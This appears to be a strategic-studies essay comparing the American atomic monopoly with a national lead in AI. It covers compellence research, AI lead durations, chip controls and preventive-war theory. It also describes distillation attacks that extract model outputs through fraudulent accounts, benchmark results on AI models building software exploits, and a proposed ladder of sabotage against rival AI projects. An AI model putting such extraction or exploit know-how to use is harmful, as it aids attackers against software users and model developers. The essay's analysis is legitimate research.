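The Berlin blockade was the most serious test of the monopoly. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops held the western half of the city. The monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading that half in June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency. Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals that supplied it. Truman answered with an airlift, and in July he sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. None could carry an atomic bomb, though newspapers called them atomic bombers. That month Truman also refused the military's request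 for custody of the atomic bombs.

Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade on 12 May 1949, having gained nothing. The airlift had kept West Berlin supplied, and a Western counter-blockade was hurting the Soviet zone. The bomb may also have helped. Soviet fighters harassed the transport aircraft but did not shoot them down. Fear of a war that could turn atomic was a good reason for that restraint, but so was fear of any war with the United States three years after the Second World War.

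In March 1949, Winston Churchill made a much larger claim for the monopoly, saying that without the American bomb, the communists would already have taken over Europe. The Soviet army did not attack, though it was much stronger than the forces facing it. But historians have found little sign that Stalin wanted to attack. He had cut his armed forces from about 11 million to 3 million by 1948, and his country was in ruins. This makes it hard to credit the bomb with preventing an attack, although Stalin might have planned differently if the United States had not had it.

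Deterring a Soviet invasion required a much less powerful arsenal than winning a war. The Harmon Report predicted that the Soviet army could reach much of Western Europe despite an atomic attack, but this doesn't count against Churchill, because a government that can seize territory may still decide that it isn't worth losing 70 cities.

In the most convincing account of Stalin's reaction, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway argues that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because any concession might suggest that the bomb frightened him. If so, the bomb made it harder for the United States to force concessions from Stalin. Its clearest benefit was that the United States could cut its armed forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million in two years and still promise to defend Western Europe, as it did formally in April 1949 by signing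 the treaty that created NATO.

### Why did the United States not attack or issue an ultimatum?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, not to forestall an imminent strike. Several prominent people wanted the United States to threaten or launch one while it still had the monopoly. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviet Union to give way, but was willing to see the threat carried out, because he wanted a world authority strong enough to prevent all future atomic wars. In October 1948 Churchill urged the Western powers to present their demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. General Groves thought that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's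 bomb programme before the programme got far.

The case for attacking early depended on how likely a later war seemed. Suppose a war during the monopoly would do 1 unit of harm, and a war after both sides had large arsenals would do 10. Attacking early then reduces the expected harm if the chance of the later war is above 10%. Many people in the late 1940s, after two world wars, thought the chance was far higher. But the calculation assumes that an early attack would end the danger. If the attack left the Soviet state intact and determined to build a bomb, the United States would suffer the first war and still risk the later one.

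Truman's government had several reasons to refuse:

- **Capability.** The country could not have forced a surrender with the bombs and aircraft it had. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, concluded that even after the expansion of 1949 an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia.
- **Allies.** Western Europe would have paid for an American attack with a Soviet occupation. The bombers also needed British airfields, so London could have stopped a preventive war simply by refusing to take part.
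- **Public opinion and morality.** NSC-68 said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. Truman shared the feeling. In July 1948 he told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In a broadcast in September 1950 he called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

An ultimatum would have avoided some of these problems only if Stalin had believed it. He had spies in the West and could see how few American troops remained in Europe. If he had refused, the United States would have had to back down or start a war that its officers did not expect to win quickly.

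The shortage of bombs does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the United States did not issue an ultimatum in 1953 either, when it had more than a thousand. Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) showed that preventive war had considerable support among American officials and officers in those years, yet successive presidents rejected it. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union could by then have retaliated with some bombs of its own, but it suggests that allies and conscience would have restrained Truman even if he had had a larger arsenal.

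### Do nuclear weapons help states to get their way?

The four years of monopoly are a single case, and political scientists have looked for a more general pattern. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence. They extended the argument in a 2017 book, whose central chapter is *Standoffs*.

They used a dataset of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state, the challenger, demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. Because some states made threats jointly, the dataset has 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

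| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

When Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for other factors, such as conventional strength and the stakes, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. They therefore claim only that nuclear weapons don't help, not that they do harm. They attribute this to the kinds of demands states usually make. A nuclear attack can't rescue hostages or capture a province intact, and it would do the attacker so much diplomatic damage that the target doubts the threat. The target also usually cares more about keeping what it has than the challenger does about taking it. For example, Britain's nuclear weapons did not persuade Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982.

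Perkovich notes that there are only ten successes, and that three of them are the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France made Serb forces withdraw heavy guns from around Sarajevo. Nuclear weapons can hardly have mattered in two others, the restoration of Haiti's president in 1994 and an election in the Dominican Republic in 1961.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue, reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats a crisis as a contest over which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 10 units by giving in, while in a nuclear war the state with more weapons would lose 100 and its opponent 200. The stronger state can rationally stand firm up to a 10% risk of war, and the weaker one only up to 5%, so the weaker one gives way first. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates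 of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, Kroenig examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with nuclear superiority was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

In the same model, superiority can fail. If the weaker state's own territory is at stake, so that it would lose 40 units by giving in, it can accept a 20% risk and will outlast the stronger state. Sechser and Fuhrmann think most attempts at compellence are like this.

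Each side has criticized the other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. Many studies based on such data also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory in a crisis, although Iraq defied the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Kroenig (2013) replied in a blog debate that their dataset was new and untested. He added that some of its results implied that military weakness helps a state coerce others, which he took as a sign of errors in the data.

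Weak states might well succeed more often, though, if they ask for less or threaten only when they expect to win. Suppose strong states demand 90% of a disputed territory, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much land. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to rule out this bias by checking what the threats were about. Nuclear states made high-stakes demands, over territory or leadership, less often than other states did (51% against 72%). This check is useful, but it doesn't measure how much each state asked for.

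More recent work tries to explain why the findings differ. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that these crises follow several different logics, so the results depend on which ones a researcher includes. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, by Downes and Glaser, separates crises that states could have avoided from those that surprised the target. States that expect to lose tend to stay out of avoidable crises, so the states that enter them are evenly matched and the nuclear balance predicts little about the outcome. A large nuclear advantage should help more when the target could not stay out. Downes and Glaser's 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, puts the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

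None of these studies measures the American monopoly directly. Kroenig's crises are between states that both had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann include disputes in which only one side had them, but most of these took place after the monopoly ended and involved small countries. Their explanation does fit 1945 to 1949 well, because Stalin cared more about Poland than Truman did and had reason to doubt that Truman would destroy cities over it.

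### Which of these limits would hold back a leader in AI?

The United States took four years to build 170 bombs, so it was weakest at the start of its monopoly, when its lead was longest. A leader in AI could be near full strength from the start, because it could copy a trained model onto all its chips within days.

How much that helps depends on the task. AI can hack or do research over a network connection, without an equivalent of the bombers and the British airfields. Physical weapons would face the delays in production and training that Fearon described, and the leader would have to station them within reach of the enemy. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that general-purpose technologies take years or decades to spread through an economy.

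Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, but a leader in AI might have no comparable demonstration. The Modern War Institute doubts that anybody will detect the arrival of superintelligence as clearly as American aircraft detected the first Soviet test, and thinks that even its developers may take time to recognise it. That would make it hard to compel a rival, which will not give in to an advantage it doesn't believe in. Proving the advantage could also destroy it. If the leader switches off a power station to show that it can, the rival's engineers will start looking for the flaw it exploited so they can fix it.

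AI might also be better suited than nuclear weapons to making credible threats. Stalin could doubt that Truman would kill millions of people over a dispute about Berlin, but a threat to close a port for a week is much easier to believe. However, a country can also endure that much more easily, and if the Harmon committee was right that the Soviet Union would have fought on after losing 70 cities, a great power is unlikely to give up anything vital over a closed port.

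The political restraints on using an AI lead could be much weaker. Truman needed allied bases and hundreds of airmen for an atomic attack, and he could not have hidden one from the public. A small team could secretly carry out a cyberattack from its own country, and a leader who would never bomb a city might approve it. Private companies also own the most advanced AI systems, whereas Truman's government owned every bomb.

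However, a United States that led in AI would face a rival with hundreds of nuclear warheads, since China already has them, along with missiles that can reach American cities. Truman faced a Soviet Union that had no nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its army's ability to overrun Western Europe was still enough to make a preventive war look unwinnable.

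## How long does a lead in AI last now?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In AI, a model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, and most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. These figures come mainly from tests of models that companies have released, so they are weak evidence about what laboratories have not released.

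### The measured gaps

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has changed hands 17 times since then. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

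Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. If the American government could draw on all the country's AI companies, it would therefore have a much longer lead over China than any one company has over the next.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers also compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results,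 and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

That is a generous test for the open models. When Epoch required them to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress if the leading score rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch estimates.

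Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months before it on the short tasks and a model released almost seven months before it in the network attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The table adds CAISI's results, taken from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and a later figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

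| Tester | Date (2026) | Model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

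UK AISI's series shows the gap in hacking narrowing up to July. Epoch's October figure is larger, but Epoch used a different method, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

### What do public tests leave out?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only seven days old at the time, so the results seemed to show that China had caught up.

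A week later the British and American testers published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), which found Kimi K3 well behind in hacking. One of their tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to build an attack using a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average.

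Comparing percentage scores can also understate a lead. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between top American and Chinese models at 3% of benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But the best models now get nearly everything right on many tests, which leaves little room for a gap. On one school mathematics contest, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and GPT-5.5 at 100%.

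Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

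### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

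OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after the announcement. CAISI later gave both models the same tests, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Anthropic released its Opus 4.8 model to the public in May.

| Test (score in %) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
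| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos Preview on the puzzles and the programming, given the margins of error, but clearly behind at building attacks. So Anthropic had some of these abilities to itself for about two weeks and others for longer. OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in two weeks by copying Mythos Preview, so it must have been close behind already, and withholding a model does not slow a rival that close.

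Chinese developers took longer. GLM-5.2, released in June, got less than 40% of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. In July Kimi K3 completed one of UK AISI's longer exercises, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. Four closed models that were already public had completed the same exercise, the best in seven of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

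Some defenders used the interval well. Mozilla said that a single Firefox update in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. About six months after Anthropic's announcement, then, anyone could download a model able to do part of what had worried the company. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, because attacking a flaw is easier with the repair as a guide. The head start was useful mainly to organisations that quickly found flaws, repaired them and updated their software.

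### How rivals catch up

A rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works, as the Soviet Union did from Hiroshima. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples from AI. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors built their own within months. Imitators still have to find out which details matter and then train a model, which might take another three months. Meanwhile, the leader keeps making progress and can also read its followers' papers.

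Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But Qian calls them exceptions in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments, so the movement of researchers between the two countries probably helps American companies more than Chinese ones.

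The most disputed route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, by sending a leading model millions of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. American companies now devote more than half their computing power to techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from what succeeds. Imitating the resulting model costs a rival much less than repeating that training.

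Anthropic has published most of the figures on the scale of the practice. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in making these accusations. But Toner (2026), a researcher on Chinese AI and former OpenAI board member, also told the Senate that the evidence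 of distillation was strong.

How much distillation helps is much less certain. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He thinks data from leading models gives training a good start but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. In its essay, Epoch takes a position between these two and guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. A distilled model may also do well on the tests its developer had in mind but worse elsewhere, and the developer still needs reinforcement learning to make it reason well across many kinds of task.

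80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China is about six and a half months behind but would be about 13 months behind if only computing power mattered, since the United States has about 16 times as much. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that distillation closes roughly half the gap and is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times their present chips. These figures are consistent if each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so quadrupling China's computing power would remove two of them and cut the 13-month gap to 6.5 months. The estimates could still be wrong, and if Beren is right, the share due to distillation is too high.

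China also gets much of its computing power from American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the limits in the export rules. Smugglers bring in others, in one case after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. The largest channel is renting chips in foreign data centres, which companies can do even when they may not import the chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it.

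A thief who copied a model's weights could skip all of this. The measured gaps can't show whether anyone has, because a government that had stolen an American model would probably use it in secret and not offer it for testing.

### What protects a lead?

Chips protect the American lead more than anything else. Laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments, so a company with more chips can try more ideas as well as train larger models. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes and distillation.

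These protections are much weaker when governments leave gaps in them. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) then reportedly delayed its next models. Anthropic said that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it doubted that this would last. The defences may also cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that the rental rules and Anthropic's defences together could stretch the gap to nine months, though Chinese companies will look for ways round both.

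Keeping a model private also protects a lead, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a hypothetical example in which following American models closely gains Chinese laboratories six months of progress. If American companies then held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to work from models six months older, and the real gap might hardly change. But the published gap would shrink, because testers would be comparing new Chinese models with old American ones. A government that watched only the public scores could wrongly conclude that it was losing its lead.

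### Is the present lead long enough?

A lead is decisive only if the leader can convert it into power before rivals match or counter it. The average American lead over China is about seven months. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means American models can handle tasks about 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 times as long as Chinese models can. If China were 13 months behind, American models could handle tasks about 9.5 times as long.

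A seven-month lead is too short to build the factories and train the military for a new kind of missile defence. By the time a state had finished, its rival would have had an equally good model for years.

Hacking, by contrast, needs no new factories, and a government might find serious flaws within weeks, well within a lead of four to seven months. The rival's reaction time is harder to estimate. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, but it had access to Mythos Preview, which a rival state would not have. A rival could still install published repairs and rely on the disconnected systems and nuclear weapons that Fearon described.

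The lead is also too short for the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind to make AI safer. If China kept up its present speed, such a pause would leave the United States about one month ahead. But China might slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the progress Chinese laboratories can make with their own chips, talent and data from the progress they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. The second kind would slow during an American pause. If it accounts for half the total and stopped completely, China would gain only three months on the United States in those six months.

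Computing power gives a similar result. At 3.25 months per doubling, American companies that gave up half their computing power would eventually lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the United States would lose some of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it. Some people in Washington wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but none of those Qian asked had a clear answer about how large it should be.

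### Will automated AI research lengthen leads?

If AI systems take over AI research, the company with the best system could improve it faster than its rivals can improve theirs. Both leading American companies claim progress towards this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

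These figures measure the share of the work AI does, not the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This calculation can underestimate the speedup, because AI also runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or overestimate it if researchers spend the time they save waiting for chips to run their experiments.

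In April, Epoch judged that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years. Opinion has since moved towards faster progress. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote that powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had expected, citing among their reasons an assessment by METR, a testing organisation, of AI's effect on Anthropic's research.

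Faster research would not necessarily make a lead last longer, for the same reason that Kokotajlo's two cars stay three seconds apart. Suppose the leader's research doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level, and a rival reaches that level seven months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 14 months at the old speed. If the rival's research also doubles in speed, it makes the same progress in seven months. The lead is still seven months, although the difference in capability is twice as large.

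The result changes if the rival has too few chips to run as many automated researchers as the leader. If its research goes only 1.5 times as fast, it needs more than nine months to cover the same ground, and it falls further behind each month. A leader that sold access to its best research models would also give competitors some of the same speed-up, which it could avoid by keeping those models private.

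## How do rivals respond to a state that is gaining a lead?

A state that is falling behind can respond in at least six ways before the leader finishes, and each has a precedent from the nuclear age.

| Response | What the rival does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Builds the capability itself | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 |
| Steal | Copies the leader's work | Soviet spies sent Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb |
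| Sabotage | Secretly damages the leader's programme | Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium |
| Attack | Openly destroys the programme | Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 |
| Compensate | Relies on a different strength | During the American monopoly, the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe |
| Bargain | Offers something in return for limits | The two superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences |

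A state that can copy the leader's work has less reason to bomb the leader. China is in this position with AI because its companies can learn from American models by distilling them. If American companies kept their best models private and made the weights impossible to steal, China would lose its easiest responses. Sabotage and attack would then look more attractive, as Katzke and Futerman warned.

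### Why would a state start a war it could avoid?

Preventive attacks are puzzling because war destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon gave the standard explanation in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). A state that is growing stronger can't commit itself to not using its future strength, so its rival can't trust any settlement to last.

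Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100 units. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer damage worth 10 units from fighting it. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 units to each state on average, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them between 40 and 60 units.

Now suppose that one of the two states is rising and in five years would win 90% of the time. Fighting would then be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to it, so it would leave its rival no more than 20. The rival would do better to fight now, which is worth 40 to it. The rising state would be glad to prevent this war by promising to leave its rival 45 permanently, because keeping 55 is better than the 40 it expects from fighting now. But the rival knows that in five years the rising state could get at least 80 by breaking the promise.

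The rival attacks because the shift in power, worth 40 units, is larger than the two states' combined cost of fighting, which is 20. If the rising state would win only 60% of the time in five years, the shift would be worth 10, and the two could find a deal that both would keep. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland similarly argues that German leaders chose to fight the First World War because they feared Russia's growth and thought they could still win at that point. Many historians dispute this, but some German generals did argue for war on those grounds.

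If the rising state already has nuclear weapons, the declining state may no longer gain by attacking. Suppose an attack carries a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation, which would inflict a loss of 1,000 units on the attacker. The expected loss from fighting rises from 10 to 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60, so a war now is worth 50 − 60 = −10. The declining state does better to wait, even if it later gives up everything in dispute. Any risk of retaliation above 4% would deter it.

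A declining state with nuclear weapons also has less to lose by waiting, because the rising state can't safely take much from it later. Fearon's claim that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI therefore matters as much to the danger of war as to the value of a lead. If he is right, China could fall well behind in AI and still be safe from invasion. But if superintelligence could disarm China, its government might lose far more than the 100 units in the example by waiting.

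The example also assumes that both states know what is coming. In "Known Unknowns" (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied what happens when they don't. They point out that many large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to build weapons. If its rival would notice the programme and attack, the state has no reason to start it, and the threat of attack alone keeps the peace. War becomes possible when the rival can't be sure whether a programme exists. A state may then start one in the hope of finishing it unnoticed, and its rival may attack to stop a programme that doesn't exist.

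Suppose a state would lose 20 units by fighting a preventive war, but 80 if it held back and its rival had a secret programme. It should attack whenever it puts the chance of a programme above 25%. If it puts the chance at 40%, it will attack, and six times out of ten it will find nothing to destroy. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq had ended years earlier.

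### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The first attacks of this kind were on Vemork, the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water for German reactor research. In November 1942, two gliders carrying British troops to the plant crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers hit the plant in November 1943. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The raids slowed German reactor research, but they were not the reason Germany never built a bomb, since the German authorities had decided in 1942 not to build one.

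The United States considered a peacetime attack when China was approaching its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the discussions in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington studied air strikes and covert raids, but a State Department planner argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly alter the balance of power. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. In terms of the theory, they expected a small shift in power and a damaging war.

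The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had been testing nuclear bombs for five years by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq never built a bomb. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer judged the raid less favourably in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011). The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a much larger secret programme to enrich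 uranium. When the Gulf War began in 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than 20. The raid may have stopped Iraq from pursuing a plutonium bomb, but it also gave Iraq reasons to pursue uranium enrichment, which was harder to detect.

Iran's nuclear programme was more advanced when Israel bombed its sites and killed several of its scientists in June 2025. The United States joined the attack on 22 June with its heaviest conventional bombs. American intelligence analysts initially estimated that the attacks had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. The attacks destroyed a lot of equipment, but they also left the attackers knowing less about what remained. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors afterwards, and the inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of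 uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade.

In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. Attacks and plans for attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies conflicted, and when the target was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept serious consequences to stop a programme that threatens them enough.

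These findings give only limited guidance about an attack on American AI. The United States and China have conflicting foreign policies, but the United States is a democracy and the two countries last fought each other more than 70 years ago, in Korea. More importantly, the dataset covers only targets that had no nuclear weapons. The closest case to an attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme was in February 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona. Iraq was already losing a war, and the missiles missed.

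### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace in AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence alone. If the rival controlled its system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try to build one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

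The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state retaliates after an attack under MAD, while under MAIM it acts before its rival's project succeeds. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

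The proposal describes a ladder of increasingly severe responses:

1. espionage, to learn how far the rival's project has got
2. covert sabotage, for instance by degrading the training of a model
3. open cyberattacks on AI projects
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

A state would escalate in steps, and only if its rival carried on, so the rival would have several chances to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, open their data centres to inspection, and avoid protecting them in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

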